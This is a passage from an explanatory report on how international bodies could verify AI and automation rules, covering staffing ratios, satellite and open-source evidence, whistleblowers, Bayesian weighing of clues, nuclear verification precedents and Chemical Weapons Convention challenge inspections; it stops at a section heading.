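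Roland Berger still considered the lights-out factory an aspiration for most manufacturers in April 2026. Machining and moulding large numbers of identical parts can run unattended for whole shifts, and the engine maker MTU has an airfoil-making process that runs for up to 66 hours. Assembly is harder to automate because products vary and robots handle cables, tubes and packaging poorly. A rule covering only sites that are empty for weeks would therefore apply to very few factories today. Extending it to sites with a handful of people per shift would bring in many more, but an outside observer would find it hard to tell which sites those were.

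Deliveries also bring people to a plant, whether or not anyone works inside. Chang'an's factory finishes a car every minute, or 1,440 a day if it never stops. If a transporter carries eight cars, 180 drivers a day have to collect them. Xiaomi's factory makes 10 million phones a year, or about 27,000 a day. At one litre per boxed phone, a single large lorry could carry a day's output. The phone factory would therefore look nearly deserted beside the car factory, even if they had the same number of staff.

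### Comparing power with the number of people

An analyst might hope to find sites that work without people by dividing each site's electricity use by the number of people seen there. The figures below are invented but realistic in size.

| Lawful site | Power | People on the day shift | Power per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary car factory | 40 MW used | 2,000 | 20 kW |
| Chip plant | 100 MW used | 1,000 | 100 kW |
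| Highly automated assembly plant | 4 MW used | 20 | 200 kW |
| Large data centre | 70 MW used | 50 | 1,400 kW |
| Gas power station | 500 MW generated | 25 | 20,000 kW |

The highest ratio in the table is a thousand times the lowest, although every site listed is legal. A threshold of 150 kW per person would pick out the data centre and the power station as well as the automated assembly plant, so the comparison makes sense only between sites of the same kind.

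The number of people is uncertain. If an analyst sees 30 cars at the data centre and assumes 1.2 people came in each, the estimate is 36 people. If only half the staff come by car, it is 72. The ratio could therefore be between about 970 and 1,940 kW per person, and error in the power estimate would widen that range.

Plants of the same kind also differ widely in how many robots they use. Lam reports that Xiaomi's car factory near Beijing finishes a car every 76 seconds with just over 700 robots, while Chang'an's finishes one every 60 seconds with about 2,000. Chang'an has more than twice as many robots for the same hourly output, though its total includes automated vehicles and the two companies may not count in the same way. National averages are further apart. Grant-Chapman and colleagues give 1,220 robots per 10,000 factory workers in South Korea (about 8 workers per robot) and 166 in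 China (about 60). Lam's figure for China is 470, nearly three times as high, which suggests that even statistics on lawful automation are too unsettled to serve as a standard.

A company can also change its ratio a great deal without breaking any rule. Changying Precision Technology, a Chinese manufacturer, reportedly replaced 90% of its workforce with automated systems. If its output stayed the same, output per worker rose tenfold. A midday count also gives the same ratio whether a site has a full night shift or none.

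### People at a site may not control it

A staffing rule is meant to ensure that somebody can stop or change the work, and even a perfect headcount would not establish that. The quality team at Philips can presumably reject a bad shaver, but it may have no say over what the robots make or how fast. Lei Jun says that Xiaomi's software finds and solves problems by itself and helps improve the production process. An engineer in such a plant might only replace the parts that the software flags.

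People can also control a site without being there. Grant-Chapman and colleagues note that many of the tasks companies demonstrate with humanoid robots still need a person to pilot the robot remotely. Designers of microreactors, small nuclear reactors often meant for isolated places, expect operators to run them partly or wholly from a distance. The rule's drafters will have to decide whether an operator 500 kilometres away counts as human control, because if so, an empty car park is not evidence of a breach.

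Outside observation is most useful at a declared site, where the verifying body can compare new images with the owner's staffing figures and several years of earlier images. Suppose an owner declares 300 people on the day shift, and the car park usually holds about 200 cars. If only 20 cars are there for three months, while lorry traffic and power use stay the same, the body has a good reason to ask what has changed. The owner may reply that the staff now come by bus, and images taken at the start of a shift could support that. Inspectors would still have to go inside to establish whether the passengers have any authority over the machines.

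## Using public records, insiders and intelligence

Building permits usually name a building's owner and purpose, which satellite images rarely show. *Open-source intelligence* means findings drawn from public material such as permits, tenders, company reports, commercial images and social media. For unpublished information, a verifying body needs information from people who have worked at a site or from a state that has spied on it.

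### What public records contain

Air-quality permits are among the most useful records for American data centres. Owners normally need them because their backup diesel generators pollute the air. Epoch AI uses these permits to learn how many generators a site will have and how powerful each one is. Owners often install enough backup to carry the site's peak load, so the generators' total capacity gives a rough estimate of that load. The method is becoming less reliable because the largest AI sites increasingly have far less backup than their peak load would require. Gas turbines need a permit too, and the application often includes blueprints, an address and the number of planned buildings.

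| Record | What it can add | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Building or air-quality permit | owner, address, planned buildings and generators | a recent image of what stands there |
| Public tender | buyer, equipment wanted, place of delivery | the contract award and the supplier's accounts |
| Company report | power, number of chips, opening dates | permits, cooling equipment, the grid operator's figures |
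| Job advertisement | town, trades and shifts | whether a declared site nearby explains the vacancies |
| Social media post | photographs taken on the ground | the original post, and landmarks that match satellite images |
| Court file | testimony, invoices, names of buyers | the other side's evidence and the verdict |

Epoch AI had six sources for the power of OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, including direct reports of its capacity and counts of its cooling equipment. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and the researchers settled on 147. Such agreement is weaker evidence if the sources copied one another, as when a newspaper repeats a company's press release.

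Permits and tenders record plans, which may never be carried out. In 2025 Bloomberg reporters went through investment approvals, tenders and company filings from western China and found plans for data centres with nearly 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips, according to RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs*. Local governments in Xinjiang and Qinghai had approved 39 of these centres in the last quarter of 2024. The companies named the H100 and H200 in their investment plans, according to Asia Business Daily's *China Secures 115,000 Nvidia AI Chips to Build Data Centers*. American officials doubted that the companies could get that many chips. The documents were good evidence of where companies meant to build, but they did little to show that the chips were there.

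Job advertisements could be more useful for verifying a staffing rule than an AI agreement. If an owner declares 300 people on the day shift but for three years has advertised only for maintenance technicians, inspectors have reason to question the declaration. Bank records could expose rented computing, which equipment accounting misses. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests using financial intelligence to detect both chip rentals and hiring. Wasil and colleagues describe a precedent in the United States, where one bank's report of suspicious transactions led investigators to an international bribery scheme and more than $100 million in criminal proceeds. They also note that an owner can buy through shell companies.

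### Detention camps behind blank map tiles

In 2018 researchers believed that China was holding Uighurs and other Muslims in around 1,200 camps in Xinjiang, but outsiders had located only a few dozen. The government first denied that the camps existed and later called them vocational training centres. Reporters could barely work in the region, and people who spoke to them risked being sent to a camp. China had also declined to renew the visa of Megha Rajagopalan of BuzzFeed News, so she searched for the camps from abroad with the architect Alison Killing and the programmer Christo Buschek.

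In *Interrogating China's "Google Maps" to Investigate the Xinjiang Detention Centers*, Killing describes having read that factories and power-station chimneys had sometimes been painted out of the street photographs on Baidu, a Chinese map service. Killing looked up a known camp in Baidu's satellite view and found a blank grey tile over it, which disappeared when Killing zoomed in further. The team checked six known camps and found blank tiles over five. A visitor had reported that the sixth was closed.

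Baidu had masked about 5 million tiles across Xinjiang, covering military bases, mines, power stations and solar farms as well as camps. The team kept only the tiles near towns and main roads, since a camp needs building materials, electricity and guards who can get to work. That left about 50,000 places to compare with images from other providers. Killing checked the first 10,000 in a week and learned what the camps looked like and where to expect them, typically on an industrial estate at the edge of a town. Almost every county seemed to have one, so the team kept searching the counties where it had found none. The satellite company Planet took new pictures of some places that had no sharp image more recent than 2006.

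BuzzFeed News' *Blanked-Out Spots on China's Maps Helped Us Uncover Xinjiang's Camps* (2020) listed 428 sites with the hallmarks of prisons or detention centres. The team believed that 315 were in use for the mass detentions, 268 of them new complexes and 47 older detention centres. The others were 63 prisons from earlier programmes, 39 camps that had probably closed and 11 that had closed. The team left out 14 sites that other researchers had identified, because the satellite evidence for them was weak.

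Nobody on the team could visit the sites, but Rajagopalan's interviews with former detainees supported some of the identifications, and photographs from the ground supported others. The team published how certain it was of each one. The count does not measure how well the blank tiles worked, because the list also includes camps from earlier databases. Baidu did not use the tiles in city centres, so a search of the tiles alone would have missed any camps there. The method also depended on how Baidu had censored its map, which the company could change as soon as the story appeared. Other searchers can still copy the use of known camps to learn what to look for. The student Shawn Zhang had found many of those camps through government documents such as tenders.

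### Missile silos under domes

A known site also led analysts to China's new missile silos in 2021. Images of Jilantai, a missile training area, had shown silo parts beside temporary shelters covering the construction. Decker Eveleth, a former fellow at the Middlebury Institute, found the same type of shelter in the desert near Yumen, spaced about 3 kilometres apart. In *Chinese ICBM Silos*, Lewis and Eveleth (2021) counted 120 silos under construction across roughly 1,800 square kilometres.

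Eveleth used near-daily images with 3-metre pixels. A typical shelter covers about 4,100 square metres, or roughly 450 pixels, so it was easy to see but would have been hard to identify without the example from Jilantai. A sharper image covers only about 80 square kilometres, so an analyst would have needed more than twenty to cover the field, and would first have had to know where the field was.

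Other details fitted the interpretation. Some images from before the shelters went up showed round excavations, and trenches appeared to connect each possible launch centre to ten silos. Lewis and Eveleth first said that work began after February 2021, but older images showed construction they had missed in March 2020. The field had therefore been visible from space for more than a year before anyone outside government reported it.

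Two more fields came to light that summer. The Federation of American Scientists announced 110 silos near Hami in July, and a US Air Force institute publicised a site in Inner Mongolia in August, according to the Arms Control Association's *New Chinese Missile Silo Fields Discovered*. Kristensen and Korda (2021) mention that some people thought the structures were wind turbines, which was reasonable because turbines elsewhere in China stand in a similar pattern. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Closer Look at China’s Missile Silo Construction* reports that builders later removed more than 40 shelters, revealing what appeared to be silo hatches. China had still neither confirmed nor denied that the sites were silos, though American officials appeared to confirm it.

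The camps and silos were numerous and built to a few standard designs, so each one that analysts identified helped them find the next. A single data centre in a converted warehouse doesn't follow a standard design that analysts could look for. Under a staffing rule, searchers would at least have many declared sites as examples from the first day, which should help much more with data centres than with robot factories.

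### Why insiders can be worth more than images

An insider can describe what happens inside a facility. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Israel's nuclear centre near Dimona, gave the *Sunday Times* photographs of the plant's interior, including its underground plutonium works. Israeli agents seized him in Rome, and he spent 18 years in prison. A verifying body that wants such evidence has to offer insiders a safer way to deliver it.

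Baker and colleagues treat whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence as three full "layers" of verification, meaning each could check compliance by itself if states implemented it completely. They class satellite images and open sources as supplements. A method passed their test for a full layer if they could outline a plausible defence against every way they had identified of evading it. Satellite images failed because a state can put a data centre under water or inside what looks like another kind of building. But hiding a site from satellites tends to involve more people, any of whom might talk. An underwater data centre, for example, may require one of the few companies with experience of building them.

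This ranking reflects what the methods could achieve at their best. Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how effective any of the three personnel-based layers would be, because a state could confine a secret project to a small, loyal and closely watched group. Their analysis draws on the literature and 18 expert interviews, and nobody has tested such a programme on a hidden data centre. Insiders could reveal things that no satellite can, but researchers have not measured an error rate for them, as they have for some image searches.

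They assume that a state may film its employees and tamper with their computers, which would make even encrypted messages unsafe. Under their whistleblower programme, the state would instead send relevant employees on regular visits to a building that the verifying body has secured. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so that a whistleblower would not stand out. Employees would read the parts of the declaration about their own work, on a screen that neither side's representatives could see, and could then report anything false.

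This arrangement is better suited to detecting a staffing breach than to finding an undeclared facility, because the state would be unlikely to send that facility's workers to meet inspectors. The body would have to rely on people outside the arrangement who knew something about the facility. Baker and colleagues list construction and maintenance workers, security guards, suppliers of chips and energy, and staff who handle finance, procurement and legal work. Wasil and colleagues add local residents.

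Money may persuade some insiders to come forward. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their information. Three people who reported the bank Merrill Lynch for misusing customers' funds received $83 million after a $415 million settlement. Rewards also tempt people to invent allegations, so Baker and colleagues suggest paying only when somebody else can confirm the claim. They also mention asylum, which could matter more than money to a worker in a state that punishes informers. Scher and Thiergart judged that states could be using spies, whistleblowers and interviews within a year.

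An employee can expose a violation in an interview without meaning to. Inspectors at a declared factory could ask several people separately who last stopped the production line, and why. Staff telling a false story would need to have agreed on many such small details. Better lie detectors would make interviews more reliable, but Baker and colleagues don't recommend developing them, because governments could abuse them.

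### Fewer workers, fewer witnesses

Baker and colleagues warn that personnel-based methods will become less effective if AI development needs fewer people. OpenAI credited 287 contributors on GPT-4, and Google DeepMind 1,254 on Gemini. One can fairly safely infer that the same problem would affect automated factories and power stations.

Suppose that each person who knows about an undeclared site has a 0.5% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *n* people reports it is then 1 − 0.995ⁿ. This is about 92% for a site with 500 workers, but about 10% for one with 20. If 300 builders, suppliers and maintenance workers also know about the site with 20 workers, the chance rises to about 80%.

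The figures are invented, and real witnesses are not independent, since fear or loyalty can silence a whole workforce at once. Builders may think they are putting up an ordinary warehouse, and most leave before the machines start, so they could give inspectors an address but not describe how the site runs. Maintenance crews can tell inspectors more, because they return and can see whether anybody else is there. If an owner automates an existing plant, the people who lost their jobs will know about the change and may have less reason to keep quiet.

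Baker and colleagues also suggest that states could require developers to train AI systems that do engineering work to refuse to help with violations and to report them. An owner could remove that behaviour, but would need people to do it, and those people could report it.

### Using a state's intelligence

Intelligence services can recruit informants and intercept messages without the suspect state's consent. Baker and colleagues would leave this work to states, which have decades of practice, because an international body with its own spies would be a new threat to every member. The IAEA has often learned of violations from national agencies, and outside tip-offs drew its attention to Natanz in Iran and to Syria's reactor. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* proposes that agencies first identify the people and organisations most likely to do forbidden work. For an undeclared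 facility, those would include companies with unexplained chips.

In an early case, satellite photographs from the United States helped the IAEA decide where to ask for access in North Korea, though the agency also had evidence of its own. Samples its inspectors took at Yongbyon in 1992 did not match the country's declaration about its plutonium. The photographs were of two places that seemed to hold undeclared nuclear waste, and the agency showed them to its board in February 1993. North Korea refused to let inspectors into the two places and announced in March that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

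A state that shares a tip may expose the person who supplied it. If only five people knew when a machine arrived, a report that mentions the date narrows the source to those five. States therefore often hand over a location and a conclusion without the evidence. Inspectors can sometimes gather separate evidence that they are free to share, for instance by ordering commercial images of the place and looking up its owner. If they find nothing, they have to decide how far to trust a claim whose evidence they can't examine.

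The information may also be false, either because a rival planted it or because an informant deceived the state that passed it on. Inspectors should ask for original documents and check the details that a forger could get wrong, as the IAEA did in 2003 when it exposed forged letters about an Iraqi uranium purchase. They also need to ask where each state got its information, because two governments that relied on the same informant have provided only one piece of evidence.

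Few states can collect much of this intelligence. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues gives special weight to independent checks by the United States and China, and Baker and colleagues think other countries could trust each of them to watch the other. That seems reasonable for sites in those two countries. But neither has much reason to report a friendly state, and both may overlook a small state that matters to neither.

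States may also suspect that the inspectors are working for somebody else. In early 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the UN's inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop for its own purposes. A verifying body could reduce this suspicion by accepting information from governments without giving them its inspectors' findings in return.

### Open and closed countries

A missing record is more suspicious in some countries than in others. If analysts find a large hall with rows of generators in Texas but no permit for it, they have good reason to look into it, and a reporter can ask the neighbours. In Xinjiang the lack of a permit would mean very little, because the authorities might never have published one.

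Even closed states produce public records, since local officials need contractors and like to announce progress. Epoch AI used a local government's announcement to estimate when one building at Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia would open. The announcement said the building had completed an official filing around 23 September 2026, and Epoch AI allowed three more months for installing servers. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, also used Huawei's documents to identify the kind of servers on the campus. To judge whether buildings were running, they looked for vapour above the cooling towers and for coloured "ghosts" in the images, which indicate that fans are turning. Their 90% range for the site's computing capacity is still wide, at 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents.

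Huawei and the local government are willing to talk about the Horinger site. A government that wanted to hide a data centre could forbid officials and contractors to publish anything about it. The verifying body would then have to depend on satellite images, foreign suppliers, other states' intelligence and people who had left the country.

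## Weighing the evidence before asking for an inspection

Undeclared facilities are rare, so even a good search will flag mostly other buildings, just as the first search for coal plants in India flagged mostly places that were not coal plants. A verifying body should therefore estimate how likely a building is to be an undeclared facility before asking to enter it. This estimate depends on the clues and on the *base rate*, the share of all candidate sites that really are undeclared facilities.

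Bayes' rule combines the two. In its odds form,

revised odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds before anyone considers the new clue. The *likelihood ratio* is the chance of seeing the clue at an undeclared facility divided by the chance of seeing it at an innocent site. Zlotnick's *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis* describes CIA trials of Bayes' rule and gives the example of troops moving towards a border. If an analyst thinks the move is twice as likely when war is coming as when it isn't, the ratio is 2 and the odds of war double.

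### Five sites among 20,000

A hypothetical country has 20,000 candidate sites, 5 of which are undeclared facilities. The prior odds for any one site are 5 to 19,995, or about 1 to 4,000. Analysts first run an image test that flags 90% of undeclared facilities and 1% of innocent sites. Its likelihood ratio is 90, so the odds for a flagged site are about 1 to 44. On average, the test flags 4.5 undeclared facilities and about 200 innocent sites (*false positives*), so about 98% of the flagged sites are innocent.

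The analysts then check whether the flagged sites use more electricity than their known business would explain. This test finds 80% of undeclared facilities and wrongly flags 5% of other sites, so it is 16 times as likely to flag an undeclared facility as another site. Finally, they search trade records for unexplained deliveries of equipment. This search finds 50% of undeclared facilities and wrongly flags 2% of other sites, a ratio of 25.

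| Sites on the list | Undeclared | Innocent | Share undeclared |
|---|---|---|---|
| All candidates | 5 | 19,995 | 0.025% |
| Flagged by the image test | 4.5 | 200 | 2% |
| Flagged by the image and power tests | 3.6 | 10 | 26% |
| Flagged by all three tests | 1.8 | 0.2 | 90% |
| Flagged by at least one test | 4.95 | 1,566 | 0.3% |

The three ratios multiply to 36,000, which turns odds of 1 to 4,000 into 9 to 1. Three fairly ordinary tests can therefore produce a list that is about 90% right. But on average that list misses more than three of the five undeclared facilities, and there is an 11% chance that it contains none of them.

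The trade test caused most of the misses, because it removed half of the remaining undeclared facilities. The sites it removed are still suspicious, since about 16% of them are undeclared facilities, some 600 times the rate among all candidates. The body should keep them as candidates but rank them below the sites with a trade record.

The bottom row shows the opposite policy, which requires only one clue. It catches nearly every undeclared facility but also flags more than 1,500 innocent sites. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) recommends the order that image analysts already follow, using cheap methods first and more expensive, more reliable ones on the suspect sites. Doctors do something similar when they test pooled samples and then retest individuals from the positive pools. In the example, this order means that analysts estimate the electricity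 use of about 204 sites instead of 20,000.

### Nobody knows the base rate

A real verifying body would not know that there were five undeclared facilities. If there were only one, 64% of the sites on the final list from the same three tests would be undeclared facilities. In a country with none, every site on the list would be innocent. If the body searched fifty countries like this one, and only one of them had undeclared facilities, the final lists together would contain an average of 1.8 undeclared facilities and 10 innocent sites. A site flagged by all three tests would then have about a 15% chance of being undeclared.

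In *Quantifying Detection Probabilities for Proliferation Activities in Undeclared Facilities*, Listner, Canty and colleagues considered using Bayes' rule for nuclear inspections but could not solve this problem. An agency that wanted to treat states equally would have to start from the same prior odds for all of them, which the researchers admit "hardly reflects reality".

Equipment accounts can at least give an upper limit on the number of undeclared sites. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them, according to figures cited by Koopmanschap and Barten, who expect further work to leave about a million untraced. That would be enough for at most a hundred sites with 10,000 chips each. Unidentified owners may be using most of those chips for ordinary purposes.

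The number of candidate sites depends on the minimum size the rule covers. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. A lower limit covers far more innocent sites, and the smaller undeclared ones are harder to recognise. An image classifier they describe found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test sample but missed all four smaller ones.

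A body could measure its own detection rate by giving analysts images of a region without telling them which sites their owners have declared. The measured rate would probably be too high, since nobody has tried to hide the declared sites. Concealment would reduce the number of sites found much more than the accuracy of the list. If it halved the image test's detection rate to 45%, the final list in the example would still be 82% correct, but it would contain, on average, only 0.9 of the five undeclared facilities.

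### Clues that rest on the same report or assumption

Multiplying the ratios is only correct if the clues are independent, meaning that a false flag from one test does not make a false flag from the next more likely. Suppose the analysts have no electricity records and estimate power by counting cooling units in the same images. A site that fooled them in the image test, such as a cold store with large fans, will fool them again. In the worst case, the power test removes no sites from the list. The trade test then leaves 2.25 undeclared facilities and 4 innocent sites, so only 36% of the listed sites are undeclared facilities, while an analyst who multiplied all three ratios would report 90%.

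Tests that use separate data can still give overlapping evidence. Zlotnick describes a large country that has threatened a small neighbour for months. By the time its troops move, the only believable peaceful explanation is that it wants to frighten the neighbour, and it would move troops for that too. The troop movement therefore barely changes the odds of an invasion. Similarly, the innocent sites left after the image and power tests are not ordinary warehouses. If eight of the ten are bitcoin mines, and the trade test flags 30% of mines because they also import a lot of computing equipment, about 2.4 innocent sites will remain and only 42% of the final list will be correct.

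Tips from informants may not be independent either. Suppose the image and power tests have flagged a site, leaving odds of 3.6 to 10 that it is undeclared, and that a tip is ten times as likely if the site is undeclared as if it is not. One tip raises the probability to 78%, and a second, independent tip raises it to 97%. If both tips came from the same person through two governments, the probability stays at 78%.

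The shared assumption may also come from the analyst. *Biases in Estimating Probabilities*, a text on intelligence analysis, warns that working out a detailed scenario makes it seem more probable. Someone who has spent a month imagining how a warehouse could hide a data centre may then mistake grey boxes on its roof for cooling units. The bias can also work the other way. In 1962 Cuban refugees claimed to have seen objects like medium-range missiles near Havana. Zlotnick suggests that an analyst who thought the Soviet Union would never do anything as foolish as putting missiles in Cuba would also find the refugees hard to believe. A simple precaution is to have different people judge each clue without knowing what the others found.

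Misses can also be linked. A small site in a shipping container has little visible cooling, uses little power and needs few chips, so if it escapes one test, it is likely to escape the others. The chance that an undeclared facility escapes all three tests in the example could therefore be higher than the 1% (0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5) expected if the tests were independent.

The agency's handling of information adds further errors. Listner and colleagues divide the work into planning, collecting, processing, analysing and passing on the results. If each step has a 10% chance of losing the decisive clue, the agency will lose it 41% of the time.

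### Searching year after year

Repeated searches raise the chance of finding a hidden site. If the body has a 30% chance of finding a particular site each year, the chance of missing it three years in a row is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. After ten years it is about 3%. If discoveries were independent, an owner with five such sites would have less than a 1% chance of keeping all of them hidden for three years.

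These figures are too optimistic if some sites are much easier to find than others. Suppose half of them have a 55% chance of being found each year and the other half only 5%. The average is still 30%, but the share that the body misses rises to 47% after three years and 30% after ten. By then nearly all the remaining sites are the difficult ones, so another year of images would find few of them, and a new kind of evidence, such as a former employee's account, would help more.

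Clues also lose value as they age. Zlotnick notes that evidence about a government's policy in January has less bearing on its policy a month later. Similarly, a two-year-old thermal image of a suspected facility is poor evidence that the site is running now, though a photograph of a foundation from the same time is still good evidence that somebody built there.

The time the body has depends on what the site can do before anyone finds it. With a 30% yearly chance of discovery, an owner who needs six months to train a forbidden AI model has an 84% chance of finishing before being discovered. Daley writes that a regime that detects the training run only after the owner has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning". A robot factory that gradually increases its output would leave more time to respond.

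### What the nuclear record can show

Decades of nuclear verification might provide real detection rates to replace invented ones. Baker reviewed agreements against acquiring nuclear weapons, American agreements with the Soviet Union and Russia to limit them, and bans on testing them. For each type, the strongest widely adopted verification system had no known major failure and had detected the few known attempts at serious cheating. Weaker systems did fail, including IAEA inspections under the older agreements without the additional protocol, which missed secret nuclear facilities in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria.

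The difficulty is that a violation nobody has discovered doesn't appear in the record. Listner and colleagues give the obvious formula for estimating a miss rate from history:

miss rate = undetected violations ÷ (undetected + detected violations)

If inspectors caught three violators and three others were never discovered, the true miss rate would be 50%, but the rate calculated from the historical record would be zero. There are also very few known attempts, and a system that missed half of all violations would still have a one in eight chance of catching three out of three. Baker calls the additional protocol "nearly untested" against secret weapons work, with Iran as the only known case of a state that pursued a weapons programme while applying it.

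Baker acknowledges that outsiders would not know about a sufficiently well-kept secret programme, but gives reasons to think there are few. States that build nuclear weapons usually want others to know, for deterrence and prestige, and only two of the ten, Israel and South Africa, were slow to announce it. New leaders have also revealed old programmes. The failures of the weaker systems eventually came to light, often through wars or changes of policy, so the absence of similar revelations about the stronger ones is some evidence that they have not failed.

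The first of these reasons applies poorly to automated facilities. The owner of a hidden data centre or robot factory gains no deterrence by announcing it, and can keep selling its output without disclosing the source. The nuclear record also depends on tips from national intelligence agencies, which Baker considers irreplaceable because the IAEA has no comprehensive process for finding undeclared sites.

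Nuclear test bans allow a fairer estimate of how often monitoring detects violations. The international sensor network detected all six of North Korea's known nuclear tests, and North Korea also announced them, so the count does not depend on the network alone. A network that detected only 60% of such tests would have had less than a 5% chance of detecting all six. But a factory produces no signal comparable to the shock wave of a nuclear explosion. For automated facilities, Baker's review is good evidence that stronger verification works better than weaker verification, but it cannot supply a detection rate.

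### How much evidence is enough

A body has to act on estimates that it knows are rough, and the evidence it needs depends on what a mistake would cost. Let *F* be the cost of taking a step against an innocent site, and *M* the cost of failing to take it against an undeclared one. The step is worth taking when

chance that the site is undeclared > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*)

If failing to send a needed request for clarification does 99 times as much harm as sending a needless one, a 1% chance that the site is an undeclared facility is enough to justify sending it. If the ratio for a visit is nine to one, the body should require a 10% chance. A false accusation does more harm than withholding a true one, and if it does 19 times as much, the body should require a 95% chance.

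With these invented costs, the body in the example would ask about all 204 sites on the image list and visit the 13 or 14 that the power test also flagged. On average, it would find 3.6 undeclared facilities and make ten needless visits. It would not accuse anyone based on the final list, which is only 90% correct even if the clues are independent. It would also have little reason to accuse anyone before a visit, since inspectors inside the building can look for direct evidence.

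According to Baker, the IAEA first asks the state to explain a significant anomaly, and may then repeat its measurements or request extra access. It can report a state to the UN Security Council without proof of a weapons programme if it can't verify that the state is complying. In practice, though, it seems to wait for fairly clear evidence.

A request for clarification can also do harm, because it warns a guilty owner, who may have time to move the machines. If they are easy to move, the body may do better to go straight to a visit. A visit to an innocent site costs money, interrupts work and may expose trade secrets. Repeated false alarms also make states less likely to act on a true one. A false accusation can do far more harm, as when wrong allegations about Iraq helped to justify the 2003 invasion. *Verification*, a book from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI),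 warns that a system designed to guarantee detection becomes overloaded with ambiguities and suspicions. This weakens the trust in the treaty that verification was supposed to build.

Waiting for certainty is also risky, because if a government will act only on unambiguous evidence, an owner can safely hide whatever leaves only ambiguous traces. *Plan A*, AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario for an agreement on AI, estimates that if China started a year before the deal, it could divert 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's computing without the United States getting "unambiguous evidence of violation". The project describes its modelling of covert efforts as very uncertain.

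O'Neill (1991), in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, used a simple model to argue that a more ambiguous system can be better at both deterring violations and avoiding false alarms. The worked example illustrates the deterrence claim. If the body visits only sites that all three tests flagged, an undeclared facility has a 36% chance of a visit. If it also visits sites on the more ambiguous list from the first two tests, the chance is 72%.

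The right threshold also depends on the other side's intentions. *Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner* (Weissenberger, 1991) modelled a government that does not know whether its partner will always comply, always cheat, or cheat only if detection seems unlikely. In some conditions the best choice was not to verify at all. This makes sense if the partner is almost certain to comply, because nearly every alarm would then be false. But few governments would be that sure about a rival, and two governments could reasonably disagree about whether to act on the same evidence.

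States will also be tempted to demand more proof against a friend than against a rival. Daley proposes that the parties agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and what its consequences will be. They could set the thresholds for a request and a visit at the same time, before anyone knows whose building will first exceed them.

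## Requesting and carrying out a challenge inspection

A government with strong evidence that a building houses an undeclared facility still needs a legal right to send inspectors inside. The most detailed right of this kind is in the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997. Article IX, as given in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, lets any member state request a challenge inspection of any location in another member state, declared or not. The inspected state, or host, has no right to refuse. No state has ever made such a request, so only practice exercises have tested the procedure.

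### From the request to access

The requesting state sends its request to the director-general of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the convention from The Hague, and to the organisation's Executive Council of 41 member states. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* sets out what the request must contain:

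- the state to be inspected, and the airport or other point of entry that the inspectors will use
- the size and type of the site
- the suspected violation, the provisions it would break, and "all appropriate information" behind the suspicion
- the name of the observer whom the requesting state wants to send

A state can meet the third requirement without revealing sensitive intelligence, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*, a US government commentary. The state can also withhold the site's location at first, as long as the director-general can pass it to the host at least 12 hours before the inspectors arrive. Under a similar rule for data centres, a state could cite a new substation and an unexplained shipment of chips without mentioning the informant who first mentioned the building. Under the convention, the requesting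 state may first ask the other government for an explanation, which is due within 10 days, but it can also request an inspection without doing so.

The council then has 12 hours to stop the inspection, which requires three quarters of all its members to consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Neither of the two states involved may vote. The council has 41 members, so stopping an inspection takes 31 votes, and a member that abstains or stays away in effect supports the inspection. If both states sit on the council, 39 members can vote, and nine abstentions are enough for the inspection to go ahead. In a chapter of Thakur and Haru's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (2006), the international lawyer Masahiko Asada calls this a "red light" formula and concludes that an inspection would follow a request almost automatically. The rule was a compromise between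 some developing countries, which feared abuse and wanted the council to decide whether each inspection should take place, and the United States and others, which wanted no vote at all.

In the invented case below, a state files its request on a Sunday evening and the inspectors arrive at the point of entry 24 hours later, at hour 0. From hour 12 onwards, each time is the latest the convention allows.

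| Hour | In the example | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| −24 | Sunday 20:00 | The state files its request, and the director-general acknowledges it within an hour |
| −12 | Monday 08:00 | The council's time to stop the inspection runs out, and the host learns the location of the site |
| 0 | Monday 20:00 | The team arrives and tells the host what it has come to investigate |
| 12 | Tuesday 08:00 | The host starts recording vehicles that leave the site |
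| 24 | Tuesday 20:00 | The host accepts the requested perimeter or proposes another |
| 36 | Wednesday 08:00 | The team reaches the perimeter and takes over the watch on the exits |
| 108 | Saturday 08:00 | After up to 72 hours of talks at the perimeter, the host gives the team access |
| 192 | Tuesday 20:00 | The 84 hours allowed for the inspection end |

The host can therefore have 12 + 36 + 72 = 120 hours, or five days, between notice and access. It may have longer to prepare if it sits on the council, because it sees the request as soon as the other state files it. In the example, this adds 12 hours, although the request might not yet name the site.

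For most declared chemical sites, the host must bring the team to the perimeter within 24 hours of its arrival and let it in after a briefing of no more than three hours. Access therefore comes at most 39 hours after notice, less than a third of the time allowed for an undeclared site. The longer limit for undeclared sites is awkward for anyone searching for them, but the OPCW already inspects most kinds of declared site and has their boundaries on file. A site never inspected before might be a military base or a private business that has nothing to do with chemical weapons, and its owner has had no chance to agree on what inspectors may see.

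### Drawing the perimeter

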